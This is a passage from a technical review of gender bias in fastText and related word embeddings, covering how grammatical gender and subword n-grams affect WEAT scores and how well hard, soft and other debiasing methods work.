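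Their method would probably remove less from fastText. With neutral contexts, the vectors for endings would no longer pick up gender from articles and adjectives. But the vector for `in>` would still pick it up from job titles that appear near *Frau* ("woman"), because the method leaves context nouns unchanged. Nouns with the same ending would also still share n-gram vectors, which by itself tends to make nouns of the same gender more similar. Gonen and colleagues did not test an algorithm that uses subwords.

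Meaning, as well as agreement, may link a noun's gender to its context. *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (2023) considers whether a noun's meaning influences both its gender and the adjectives people use with it. If so, some of the similarity between nouns of the same gender would reflect their meanings.

### fastText in seven languages

Lauscher and Glavaš translated WEAT into six languages and applied it to fastText vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia. They dropped the four tests that depend on American names missing from the other languages' vocabularies. These are the effect sizes for the remaining six, where "n.s." again means not significant:

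| WEAT test | English | German | Spanish | Italian | Croatian | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flowers and insects | 1.67 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| 2. Instruments and weapons | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| 6. Male and female names, career and family | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.87 | 1.85 |
| 7. Maths and arts, gender | 1.30 | 0.46 n.s. | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.72 n.s. | 0.59 n.s. | −0.88 |
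| 8. Science and arts, gender | 1.30 | 0.05 n.s. | 1.16 | 0.10 n.s. | 0.13 n.s. | 0.37 n.s. | 1.72 |
| 9. Physical and mental illness | 1.72 | 0.82 n.s. | 1.71 | 1.57 | −0.40 n.s. | 1.73 | 1.09 n.s. |

The association of maths and science with men is not significant in German, Croatian or Russian. In Italian it is significant for maths but not for science, and only Spanish matches English on both tests. Test 6, whose targets are first names, gives high scores in every language.

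Lauscher and Glavaš conclude from the generally low German scores that German texts are less biased. Grammatical gender could also explain the results of the two gender tests. The German words for mathematics, algebra, geometry, equations and numbers are all feminine (*Mathematik*, *Algebra*, *Geometrie*, *Gleichungen*, *Zahlen*), whereas two of the arts words are masculine (*Tanz*, "dance", and *Roman*, "novel"). This pulls the maths words towards the female terms regardless of what German authors think of women in maths.

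A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Count each masculine noun as +1, each feminine noun as −1 and each neuter noun as 0, and let γ be the amount by which grammatical gender shifts a word's association. Then:

difference in means = social difference + γ × (average gender of X − average gender of Y)

Suppose the social difference is 0.04 and γ is 0.05. If all the maths words are feminine and a quarter of the arts words are masculine, with the rest feminine, the average grammatical genders are −1 and −0.5. The measured difference is then 0.04 − 0.025 = 0.015, which is less than half of the social bias. If all the arts words were masculine, the measured difference would be −0.06 and the bias would appear to reverse.

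Grammar can't explain the whole table. Test 9 has nothing to do with gender, yet its score is not significant in German and Croatian either. The only significant reversal, on test 7, is in Turkish, which has no grammatical gender. Turkish also has the highest score on test 8, although the two tests use nearly the same arts words, so these short lists seem to give erratic results. (The six Turkish scores average 0.97, but Lauscher and Glavaš give 0.88, so one of these numbers is probably wrong.)

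### Rebalancing the word lists

Lauscher and Glavaš anticipated part of the problem. They had native speakers correct the automatic translations and supply both forms wherever a translation showed gender, as with *Freund* and *Freundin* ("friend"). This works for words for people but not for abstract nouns such as *ciencia* ("science"), which is feminine and has no masculine form.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that nearly all the Spanish nouns for maths, science and the arts were feminine, so they considered the results misleading. By the formula above, the effect of gender would cancel out if both lists were entirely feminine. But even a few masculine nouns can distort a comparison of such short lists, and they increase the spread that WEAT divides by.

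Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore replaced many of the nouns with adjectives and included both forms, such as *científico* and *científica* ("scientific"). This brings each list's average gender close to zero. For fastText, it also balances the endings, because the n-gram `co>` in one form offsets `ca>` in the other.

They also fixed problems unrelated to grammar. Names like *Amy*, which Lauscher and Glavaš had left untranslated, are uncommon in Spanish-speaking communities and suggest a higher social class. The translation of *firearms* was *arma de fuego*, a three-word phrase that has no vector of its own. For bias against migrants, which WEAT doesn't cover, they wrote a new test that compares names by their association with pleasant and unpleasant words, again with balanced genders. They used the new lists in their work on Spanish hate speech but did not report how the rebalancing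 changed Lauscher and Glavaš's scores.

### Two gender directions

Another approach is to keep the words and separate the two kinds of gender in the vectors. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) did this in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, using fastText vectors that Facebook had trained on Wikipedia. They computed one direction from pairs such as *mujer* ("woman") and *hombre* ("man"), as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done in English. They computed a second direction, for grammatical gender, from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns, using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups. This second direction predicted a noun's grammatical gender with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

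The two directions overlapped, with a cosine of 0.39, partly because *mujer* is feminine in both senses. Zhou and colleagues removed the overlap by subtraction:

semantic direction = first direction − (first direction · grammatical direction) × grammatical direction

In Spanish, most inanimate nouns lay near zero on the resulting semantic direction. Male and female job titles lay on opposite sides, as they should, but the female ones lay further out. Zhou and colleagues count this asymmetry as bias. For a pair of job titles, they define it as:

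bias = | |s(masculine form)| − |s(feminine form)| |

Here *s* is the WEAT association with male and female terms. *Doctor* and *doctora* can therefore differ in gender by any amount, provided they are equally far from neutral. The corresponding score over all the job titles was 3.69 for Spanish and 2.34 for French. The most effective method in the study removed the gender direction from English vectors, aligned the Spanish or French vectors with them, and then shifted each pair until it was symmetrical. This reduced the scores to 0.31 and 0.24, and neither was significant. Much of the drop is unsurprising, since the test measures the kind of symmetry that the method imposes.

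Spelling could also produce asymmetry. *Doctora* has eight n-grams that *doctor* lacks, while *doctor* has only four that *doctora* lacks, so the feminine form has more n-grams of its own that could carry a gender signal. *Enfermera* and *enfermero* have eight each, so this explanation works for some pairs but not others. Zhou and colleagues' grammatical direction may combine agreement and spelling, but they did not compare fastText with an algorithm without subwords, so the study can't show how much each contributes.

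Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, went further and removed several directions, because one may not hold all the grammatical information. They also used pre-trained fastText vectors, in French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish. They trained a linear classifier to predict a noun's grammatical gender, removed the direction it relied on, and trained a new classifier on the altered vectors. Repeating this reduced accuracy from 96% to 50%, the same as guessing between two genders.

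The association between nouns and their grammatical gender fell by an average effect size of 1.3 in French, German and Italian and by 0.56 in Polish and Spanish. It weakened for over 90% of 10,000 inanimate nouns. After the change, differences in WEAT scores between languages also matched Implicit Association Test results from the corresponding countries more closely. This is good evidence that grammar had distorted the original scores, but it doesn't show how much of the distortion came from n-grams, because this study didn't isolate them either.

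### German fastText and GloVe

A bachelor's thesis from Munich comes closer to a test of subwords. Prokosch (2023), in *Examining and Mitigating Gender Bias in German Word Embeddings*, applied Zhou and colleagues' methods to German vectors from both fastText and GloVe. For five occupations, the bias by Zhou and colleagues' definition was as follows:

| Occupation | fastText | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
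| Hunter (*Jäger*, *Jägerin*) | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Dancer (*Tänzer*, *Tänzerin*) | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Educator (*Erzieher*, *Erzieherin*) | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Worker (*Arbeiter*, *Arbeiterin*) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Doctor (*Arzt*, *Ärztin*) | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Over a larger set of job titles, the total was 3.64 for fastText and 1.47 for GloVe. The two embeddings differed most on the masculine forms. In fastText these were almost neutral, with associations between 0.04 and 0.12, compared with 0.20 to 0.38 in GloVe. The feminine forms were strongly female in both.

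This is what we would expect from the n-grams. The ending -erin gives *Arbeiterin* n-grams that it shares with other female job titles, while `er>` connects *Arbeiter* to *Mutter* as well as to *Vater* ("father"). On career and family words, whose endings don't mark a person's sex, the WEAT statistic was about the same in both embeddings (0.43 for fastText and 0.40 for GloVe). So fastText's extra bias seems specific to words whose spelling shows gender.

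German usage may also explain part of the asymmetry. People often use the masculine form for mixed groups or when the sex is unknown, so the contexts of *Lehrer* are less clearly male than those of *Lehrerin* are female. This would affect GloVe too, and may be why its pairs are also asymmetrical, but it doesn't explain why fastText's pairs are more asymmetrical than GloVe's.

Prokosch also found that fastText vectors predicted the three German genders with 94% accuracy and GloVe vectors with 90%, and suggested that suffixes may be the reason. Nouns formed with *-chen*, for instance, are always neuter, including *Mädchen* ("girl"). But both embeddings misclassified *Junge* ("boy") as feminine. This looks like an effect of spelling, since many German nouns ending in *-e* are feminine, but GloVe made the same mistake without using spelling.

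Both sets of vectors were trained on the German Wikipedia, but by different groups and with algorithms that differ in much more than subwords. The thesis therefore supports a role for endings but doesn't prove it. The missing control is a comparison of fastText with and without n-grams, and German job titles ending in *-in* would be a better place to look for an effect than anything in English.

### Recent work on contextual models

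Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, extended the work of separating grammatical gender from semantic gender to four contextual models. They placed about 6,000 inanimate nouns each in Spanish and French in neutral templates or Wikipedia sentences, then estimated the grammatical direction in three ways. The simplest, subtracting the average feminine vector from the average masculine one, worked best. On average, removing this direction reduced the gender gap between inanimate nouns by 93% and preserved 82% of the gap between male and female job titles. Linear discriminant analysis, which Zhou and colleagues used, reduced the gap between nouns by only 44%.

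These percentages are hard to interpret. One of Xiao and Li's formulas measures the gap along the direction they have just removed, where it would always be zero. Elsewhere they describe measuring it along the semantic gender direction, which fits the results better. When a model splits a noun into pieces, they represent the noun by averaging the pieces' vectors, and they do not examine whether the pieces that contain endings carry the gender signal.

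Earlier work suggests that grammar distorts bias scores in contextual models too. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of BERT, cites a 2020 finding that gender marking in word forms accounted for more of the gender bias measured in German than stereotypes did.

### Chinese characters with a female component

Subwords that mark gender might also help a model tell gender from stereotype. Chinese has no grammatical gender, but most characters contain a radical, a component that often hints at the meaning. The radical 女 ("female") appears in the characters for *sister*, *wife*, *mother* and *grandma*. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Unsupervised Mitigation of Gender Bias by Character Components* that if a model learned from radicals which words are gendered by definition, it would be less likely to treat other words as gendered.

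They trained CBOW on the Chinese Wikipedia. One version builds context words as Jiao and Luo's model does, but with radicals instead of characters:

context word = ½ × (word vector + average of the radical vectors)

On a Chinese translation of SemBias, the test with four word pairs per question, the model with radicals picked the pair gendered by definition in 93.4% of questions, compared with 72.5% for ordinary CBOW. It picked the stereotyped pair in 3.9%, compared with 17.7% for CBOW. Unlike many debiasing methods, this one needs no lists of gendered words.

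Sharing parts of words doesn't produce this result by itself. Four other Chinese models that use characters or radicals chose the right pair in only 52% to 64% of questions, fewer than ordinary CBOW. Chen and colleagues suggest that the other information in those models dilutes the gendered radicals.

The high score may not mean that stereotypes have weakened. The character for *she* (她) contains the radical 女, while the one for *he* (他) has a different radical. If the finished vectors include the radical part, as Chen and colleagues' explanation implies, the difference between *he* and *she* includes the vector for 女. So does the difference between *priest* and *nun*, because the Chinese word for *nun* also contains 女, but the difference between *doctor* and *nurse* does not. The model could therefore find the right pair from the radical alone, even if *nurse* were as close to *she* as before.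 Chen and colleagues did not run WEAT or measure the bias of individual occupations, which would have tested this.

The radicals also had a cost. On analogies about family members, accuracy fell from 60% with ordinary CBOW to 50%.

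## Can the bias be removed after training?

Developers who rely on downloaded vectors can only edit the vectors themselves. After developing measures of gender bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the best-known methods for removing it this way, hard debiasing and soft debiasing. Both work on any table of word vectors, whichever program produced it.

### Hard debiasing

Hard debiasing starts from the gender direction *g*, a vector of length 1, and has two steps. The first, neutralise, subtracts the gender component from every word that ought to be neutral:

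w′ = w − (w · g) g, then divide w′ by its length

The result has a projection of zero on the gender direction.

The second step, equalise, works on pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*, which should differ only in gender. Let *n* be the average of the two vectors after subtracting its gender component. If *g* points towards the female end, the new vectors are:

grandmother′ = n + √(1 − |n|²) g

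grandfather′ = n − √(1 − |n|²) g

The two words now have the same meaning apart from gender, and they lie equally far from neutral. An example with invented vectors, in which *g* is (1, 0, 0), shows the effect of both steps:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| babysit | (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) | (0, 0.68, 0.73) |
| grandmother | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | (0.47, 0.88, 0) |
| grandfather | (−0.28, 0.96, 0) | (−0.47, 0.88, 0) |

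Before debiasing, *babysit* has a cosine of 0.77 with *grandmother* and 0.44 with *grandfather*. Afterwards it has a cosine of 0.60 with both.

The method requires identifying which words are neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the gendered words instead, because there are far fewer of them. They searched dictionary definitions for terms like *female* and *husband*, checked the results by hand and kept 218 words. To cover the full vocabulary of three million words and phrases, they trained a classifier on this list, which expanded it to 6,449. The classifier's F-score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.63, so it probably misses some gendered words and includes some neutral ones. The handmade list also contains *waitress* and *actress* but not *waiter* or *actor*, so hard debiasing removes the gender of *waiter* and keeps that of *waitress*.

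The method did well on the Google News vectors by its inventors' own measures. Crowd workers judged the 150 best analogies to *she* and *he* that a program found in the vectors, and rated 19% as stereotypes before debiasing and 6% after. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to…" changed from *nurse* to *physician*, and accuracy on a standard analogy test stayed at 57%.

### Soft debiasing

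Equalising can remove useful differences. *Grandfather* is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", and *grandmother* is not. Soft debiasing is meant to preserve more of the original embedding. It multiplies every word vector by the same matrix T, chosen to make this quantity as small as possible:

sum over all pairs of words v and w of (Tv · Tw − v · w)² + λ × sum over neutral words n of (Tn · Tg)²

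The first part measures how much the similarities between words change, and the second measures how much gender remains in the neutral words. The number λ sets the balance between them, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used 0.2. A very large λ has the same effect on neutral words as the neutralise step. In their tests, soft debiasing removed less gender bias than hard debiasing.

### What changes when words share n-grams?

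fastText words share subword parameters during training, but the finished table has a separate row for each word in the vocabulary. A developer can therefore change the row for *waiter* without affecting *waitress* or any other word, just as in word2vec.

Subwords matter once a program builds vectors for words missing from the table. The argument in the rest of this subsection follows from fastText's formula, and nobody appears to have published a test of it.

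Suppose a recruitment program neutralises *receptionist* in the table and uses the original n-gram vectors for any word it can't find there. If an applicant misspells the job as *receptionnist*, the program builds a vector from the misspelling's 46 n-grams, 32 of which also occur in the correct spelling. Neutralising *receptionist* didn't change the n-gram vectors, so the misspelt word may lean towards *she* almost as much as *receptionist* originally did.

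There is a simple remedy, because subtracting the gender component is a linear operation. If a word's vector *u* is the sum of its unit vectors *z*, then:

u − (u · g) g = sum over all units of (z − (z · g) g)

Subtracting the gender component from every n-gram and whole-word row therefore removes it from every word the program can build. This also works if the program averages the units or uses Mikolov and colleagues' 2017 formula, which adds the average of the n-grams to the word's own vector. Hash collisions don't matter, since the developer edits every slot in the table. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) describes a similar edit to the subword vectors of the contextual model BERT.

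The trouble is that this removes gender from *mother* and *waitress* too. Hard debiasing is selective, and the selection is by word, whereas the n-grams belong to many words at once. *Waiter* and *waitress* have six n-grams in common (`<wa`, `wai`, `ait`, `<wai`, `wait` and `<wait`). Suppose that their gender components, with female as positive, break down as follows:

| | Six shared n-grams | All other units | Total |
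|---|---|---|---|
| waiter | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| waitress | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

A developer editing only the shared n-grams would have to add 0.20 to them to bring *waiter* to zero, which would raise *waitress* to 0.70. With a sum, any such edit shifts both words by the same amount, so it can't bring one to zero without changing the other. With an average, *waitress* moves 70% as far as *waiter* because it has 27 units and *waiter* has 19.

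Editing the n-grams that *waiter* and *waitress* don't share also changes the vectors of other words that contain them. The ending `ess>` helps mark *waitress* as female, but it also occurs in *business* and *kindness*. The ending `er>` occurs in *waiter*, *mother* and *computer*.

A developer can correct the known words by removing gender from all the n-grams and whole-word rows, then putting it back into the whole-word rows of *mother*, *waitress* and the other words on the list. No other word uses those rows, so every known word then has the gender it should have. The only errors are in unseen words that ought to be gendered, such as a misspelling of *waitress*. For many applications, these errors would matter little.

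Soft debiasing doesn't have this problem. It multiplies all word vectors, including those of gendered words, by the same matrix T, and this operation is also linear. Multiplying every unit vector by T therefore gives an unseen word exactly the vector it would have had if it had been in the table.

Both options require the n-gram vectors. fastText's *Wiki word vectors* for 294 languages come either as text alone or as text with a binary file. Someone who edits only the text file and later loads the binary file will get the original bias back.

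### Three sets of downloaded vectors

Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore (2023), in *On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding*, applied both methods to downloaded vectors from word2vec, fastText and GloVe. Each cell of the table gives the WEAT scores for word2vec, fastText and GloVe, in that order:

| Words compared | Before | After soft debiasing | After hard debiasing |
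|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.35 / 0.38 / 0.41 | −0.12 / 0.03 / −0.10 | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.01 |
| Maths and arts | 0.71 / 0.66 / 0.38 | −0.20 / 0.19 / −0.01 | −0.09 / 0.01 / −0.03 |
| Science and arts | 0.90 / 0.89 / 1.06 | −0.01 / 0.29 / −0.07 | 0.00 / 0.09 / −0.06 |
| Intelligence and appearance | 1.18 / 0.94 / 0.96 | −0.12 / 0.16 / 0.04 | −0.21 / −0.14 / −0.09 |
| Intelligence and sensitivity | 0.91 / 0.45 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.12 / 0.03 | −0.07 / −0.06 / −0.07 |
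| Positive and negative words | −0.40 / −0.32 / −0.42 | −0.30 / −0.27 / −0.23 | −0.18 / −0.13 / −0.05 |
| Men's and women's roles | 1.83 / 1.81 / 1.78 | 0.97 / 1.06 / 0.87 | 0.74 / 0.78 / 0.82 |

Hard debiasing worked about equally well on all three embeddings. The average absolute score fell from 0.90 to 0.19 in word2vec, from 0.78 to 0.18 in fastText and from 0.81 to 0.16 in GloVe. Soft debiasing left an average of 0.30 in fastText, compared with 0.28 in word2vec and 0.19 in GloVe. The largest gap between fastText and word2vec was on science and arts, where fastText scored 0.29 and word2vec scored −0.01. But on intelligence and sensitivity, word2vec kept more bias than fastText.

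Low WEAT scores after hard debiasing are weaker evidence that bias has been removed than they seem. Bolukbasi and colleagues prove that a neutralised word has the same cosine with both members of any equalised pair. A WEAT that compares neutralised words using only equalised pairs therefore always gives zero, regardless of which algorithm produced the vectors or how much bias remains elsewhere. Nonzero scores come from test words that were not neutralised or equalised.

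The analogy test gave a less favourable picture. Fersini and colleagues used SemBias, the test with four word pairs per question. These are the results for fastText:

| Pair chosen | Before | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition | 91.1% | 77.7% | 82.0% |
| Stereotyped | 6.5% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Unrelated | 2.3% | 17.5% | 11.9% |

Hard debiasing barely reduced the share of stereotypes, and it made the programs worse at recognising pairs that really are gendered. Where they lost correct answers, they mostly chose unrelated pairs instead. Fersini and colleagues take this decline as a sign that bias remains, but it looks more like damage to legitimate information about gender. fastText lost the most, nine percentage points compared with three for the other two programs. Part of the reason may be that Bolukbasi and colleagues drew their list of gendered words from the word2vec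 vocabulary.

This comparison has two serious limits as evidence about subwords. First, the vectors were trained on different text: word2vec's on Google News, GloVe's on Common Crawl, and fastText's on a mixture of Wikipedia, news and other web text. Second, it is unclear whether the fastText vectors used subwords at all. Fersini and colleagues' description fits both the version with subwords and the version without on fastText's download page, *English word vectors*.

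### HardWEAT and SoftWEAT

Some later methods are designed to lower the WEAT score directly. *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings* (Popović, Lemmerich and Strohmaier, 2020) presents two that reduce gender, racial and religious bias at the same time.

HardWEAT combines the directions for gender, race and religion into a weighted average and neutralises other words against it. It then discards the original positions of the group words, such as male and female terms or Muslim and Christian ones, and spaces them evenly around circles so that no group is closer to any of the tested attributes. This brought the measured bias to exactly zero for all three categories in fastText, GloVe and word2vec, as expected, since the method places the words to produce that score.

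The drawback is that the group words lose much of their relationship to the rest of the vocabulary. Popović and colleagues illustrate this with GloVe, whose correlation with people's similarity ratings on one dataset fell from 0.76 to 0.63. They don't give the corresponding fastText figures in the paper itself.

SoftWEAT is more gradual. It moves the group words and their nearest neighbours towards a direction at right angles to the attributes that they are too close to. A setting λ determines how far they move, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). For religion, the average WEAT effect size changed as follows:

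| | Before | λ = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| word2vec | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GloVe | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

A weak setting helped fastText more than it helped the others, but stronger settings made fastText worse again. Its scores for gender and race also rose when λ went from 0.4 to 0.6. Popović and colleagues point out that moving words away from one set of attributes can bring them closer to another. Moving *male* away from science, for example, might bring it closer to *aggressive*. They don't explain why this would affect fastText at lower settings than GloVe.

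At full strength, SoftWEAT left more of all three kinds of bias in fastText than in the other two programs. This is the clearest evidence that finished fastText vectors are harder to debias, but a developer would choose a lower setting. The same doubts about the training text and the file apply here. Popović and colleagues used a fastText download with two million words, which also comes in both versions.

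### The clusters that remain

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), the most influential criticism of debiasing, applies to all of these programs. It argues that removing the gender direction mostly hides the bias. After hard debiasing, *nurse* is no closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*, which are also stereotyped as female.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most female-biased and 500 most male-biased words in the Google News vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 99.9% accuracy before hard debiasing and 92.5% after it. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original bias of 98.3% of the test words from the original vectors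 and 88.9% from the debiased ones.

Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three of the gender WEATs using first names instead of words like *he* and *sister*, which hard debiasing is designed to handle. All three associations were still significant, although the one for science and arts was only just so (p = 0.047).

Changing the training objective instead of the finished vectors didn't remove the bias. Gonen and Goldberg tested a version of GloVe that concentrates gender in the last number of each vector, so that users can delete that number. The clusters still matched the original bias with 85.6% accuracy, and the classifier reached 96.5%.

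A short calculation shows why so much survives. The similarity of two vectors of length 1 is the product of their gender components plus the similarity of everything else:

w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + rest

In the Google News vectors, the average occupation has a gender component of 0.08, so for two typical occupations the gender term in their similarity is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. Even for two words with components of 0.3, it is only 0.09. Neutralising the words removes this term but leaves the rest of the similarity, which comes from the other 299 dimensions. Words that were neighbours will therefore mostly remain neighbours.

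Words can still cluster by gender after debiasing for reasons other than prejudice. The most biased words in the experiment included *bra* and *breastfeeding* on the female side and *rookie* and *training camp* on the male side, and an algorithm could separate many such words by topic alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noted that *mathematician* and *geometry* are both male-biased but similar for good reasons. Gonen and Goldberg are concerned that an application could use the clusters. For example, a program that screens CVs could learn to prefer words from the male cluster without ever using *he* or *she*.

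They didn't test fastText, but James and Alvarez-Melis (2019), in *Probabilistic Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings*, did. They measured the gender component of words that ought to be neutral and also the balance of male- and female-biased words among each word's neighbours. For the second measure, 0 means an even split and 0.5 means that all the neighbours lean the same way. The other methods in the table are their own:

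| Method | Gender component | Imbalance among neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.895 | 0.323 |
| Removing the gender direction | 0.096 | 0.328 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.320 | 0.250 |
| Balanced neighbours | 1.705 | 0.083 |
| Both of these | 0.372 | 0.034 |

Removing the gender direction cut the gender component by 97% but left the neighbours as unbalanced as before, so Gonen and Goldberg's finding also holds for fastText vectors.

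James and Alvarez-Melis's own approach uses the probabilities that skip-gram computes. The first part adjusts the vectors until a word such as *doctor* is about as probable given *man* as given *woman*. The second does the same with the word's male- and female-biased neighbours. The combination did well on both measures without much loss on standard tests of quality. This is a promising reply to Gonen and Goldberg, but the second part optimises almost the same quantity that the neighbour test measures. The experiment also covered only the 22,000 most common words, so it provides little evidence about rare words, whose vectors depend most on shared n-grams.

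*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* offers a theoretical explanation for the clusters. It proves that removing the gender direction can be equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus, if the vectors reproduce the word statistics without error. However, "unbiased" here refers only to the word pairs that define the direction. Debiasing usually uses only a few pairs, and a word that is neutral between *he* and *she* can still be biased with respect to other pairs. The proof explicitly covers skip-gram and GloVe. It also requires vectors to keep their original lengths, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues first scale them all to length 1.

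### Would removing more directions help?

A developer could remove several directions if one isn't enough. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, tried this on GloVe, word2vec and fastText. They applied principal component analysis to the differences between the vectors of paired words such as *he* and *she*, then removed the resulting directions one after another, starting with the most important.

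The first direction accounted for about 48% of the variation between the pairs, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for over 93%. Removing the first direction brought direct bias close to zero in all three embeddings, and removing more made little difference. This result partly follows from the definition of direct bias, which is a vector's projection on the gender direction, so removing that direction also removes the projection.

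As Kresin and colleagues removed more directions, the WEAT scores fell slowly and unevenly, and sometimes rose. Removing any single direction had little effect. They conclude that the associations WEAT measures are spread over many dimensions. Each further removal also moved the vectors more and changed more of their nearest neighbours, so removing many directions damages the embedding without reliably reducing bias.

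This seems to contradict the low WEAT scores that Fersini and colleagues found after removing one direction. The equalise step probably explains the difference. Hard debiasing makes *he* and *she* identical except along the gender direction, so neutral words can't be closer to one than to the other. Kresin and colleagues only subtract directions, so all the other differences between *he* and *she* remain and can still affect WEAT scores.

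fastText behaved like the other two programs in this study. But Kresin and colleagues show its results only as curves scaled for comparison, and they don't specify which fastText vectors they used. Their work supports the general point that bias isn't confined to one direction more strongly than it supports any comparison between algorithms.

### Is fastText harder to debias?

The best comparison so far is the 2019 debiasing study that trained CBOW, GloVe and fastText on Wikipedia. Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing*, tested three new methods on all three embeddings:

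- **Projection** subtracts one direction from every word. The direction comes from the differences between the two target sets, for example science words minus arts words, and not from *he* and *she*.
- **Alignment** finds a rotation that carries one target set onto the other, and replaces each vector with the average of its original and rotated versions.
- **DebiasNet** trains a small neural network to make the two target sets equally similar to the attribute words while changing the vectors as little as possible.

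These are the WEAT effect sizes, where "n.s." means not significant:

| Test and method | fastText | CBOW | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and arts, before | 1.30 | 0.81 n.s. | 1.28 |
| Projection | 0.96 | 0.38 n.s. | 0.95 |
| Alignment | 0.10 n.s. | 0.14 n.s. | 1.08 |
| DebiasNet | 0.05 n.s. | 0.45 n.s. | 0.83 n.s. |
| Flowers and insects, before | 1.67 | 1.13 | 1.38 |
| Projection | 0.08 n.s. | −0.07 n.s. | 0.44 n.s. |
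| Alignment | 1.57 | 0.44 n.s. | 0.96 |
| DebiasNet | 0.18 n.s. | 0.60 | 0.55 |

fastText's score fell by more than GloVe's in five of the six comparisons. The exception was alignment on flowers and insects, which had almost no effect on fastText. On science and arts, the same method nearly eliminated fastText's bias and hardly changed GloVe's. How easy an embedding is to debias therefore seems to depend on the combination of method and test, and fastText comes out of this comparison rather well.

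These fastText vectors probably did use subwords. *DEBIE* (Friedrich, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021) describes a debiasing tool that comes with the English file from fastText's Wikipedia collection, which Facebook trained with skip-gram and the usual n-grams. If the 2019 study used the same file, fastText differed from CBOW in its training method as well as in its use of subwords. Lauscher and colleagues also chose the words for training their debiasing methods from a vector space based on fastText, which may have given fastText another advantage.

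The study also included a reply to Gonen and Goldberg. After projection, a clustering algorithm separated science words from arts words in fastText with 63% accuracy, down from 100%, and a classifier did no better than chance. Scores on two tests of word similarity didn't fall. But Gonen and Goldberg had clustered words by gender bias, and science and the arts differ in much more than gender bias. Projection succeeds here by removing much of the difference between the two subjects. Lauscher and colleagues acknowledge this problem with flowers and insects, which someone might want to be equally pleasant but still distinguishable.

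*Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2021) describes a method that uses dictionary definitions to reduce bias. The method reduced bias in word2vec, fastText and GloVe embeddings. It removed almost all the measured bias from word2vec and fastText, but GloVe was again harder to debias.

For words in a finished table, the claim that fastText is harder to debias has little support. Soft debiasing and strong settings of SoftWEAT left somewhat more bias in fastText, but the embeddings compared were trained on different texts, and the fastText vectors may not have used subwords. A researcher could run a much cleaner test by applying hard debiasing, soft debiasing and SoftWEAT to Facebook's paired downloads, with and without subwords, and comparing the bias that remains, including the clusters.

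The claim that fastText may be harder to debias is more plausible for words whose vectors a program builds from n-grams after the debiasing, because editing the table of word vectors doesn't change them. Removing gender from the n-grams fixes that, but it also removes gender from unseen words that should have it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues were not discussing these words when they suggested that fastText may be harder to debias. They used Attract-Repel, which pulls chosen words together and pushes others apart, because projection leaves clusters intact.

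## Does debiasing fastText change the bias of applications?

Lowering a WEAT score helps only if the applications that use the vectors then treat people more equally. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no earlier research confirming that this happens, although they counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences. They tested whether it does by training hundreds of models on word2vec and fastText vectors. The claim that fastText may be harder to debias comes from their explanation of one result.

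### How the experiment worked

A single embedding gives one WEAT score and one performance gap, which can't show whether the two rise and fall together. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore made many versions of each embedding, some with less bias than the original and some with more. For each version they did the following:

1. They measured the WEAT effect size.
2. They trained an application on the vectors, which stayed fixed during this training.
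3. They measured the gap in the application's precision and recall between two groups.

They then computed the correlation between the WEAT scores and the gaps.

They tested the coreference system on WinoBias, a set of sentences about people with stereotyped occupations. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", *he* refers to the physician, and a second version uses *she*. The gap is the system's performance on sentences that fit the stereotype minus its performance on those that go against it. The English hate speech system classifies tweets, and its gap is the difference in performance between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women. Two Spanish tests cover hate speech against women and against migrants. Spanish has no coreference test because its gender marking would reveal the answers.

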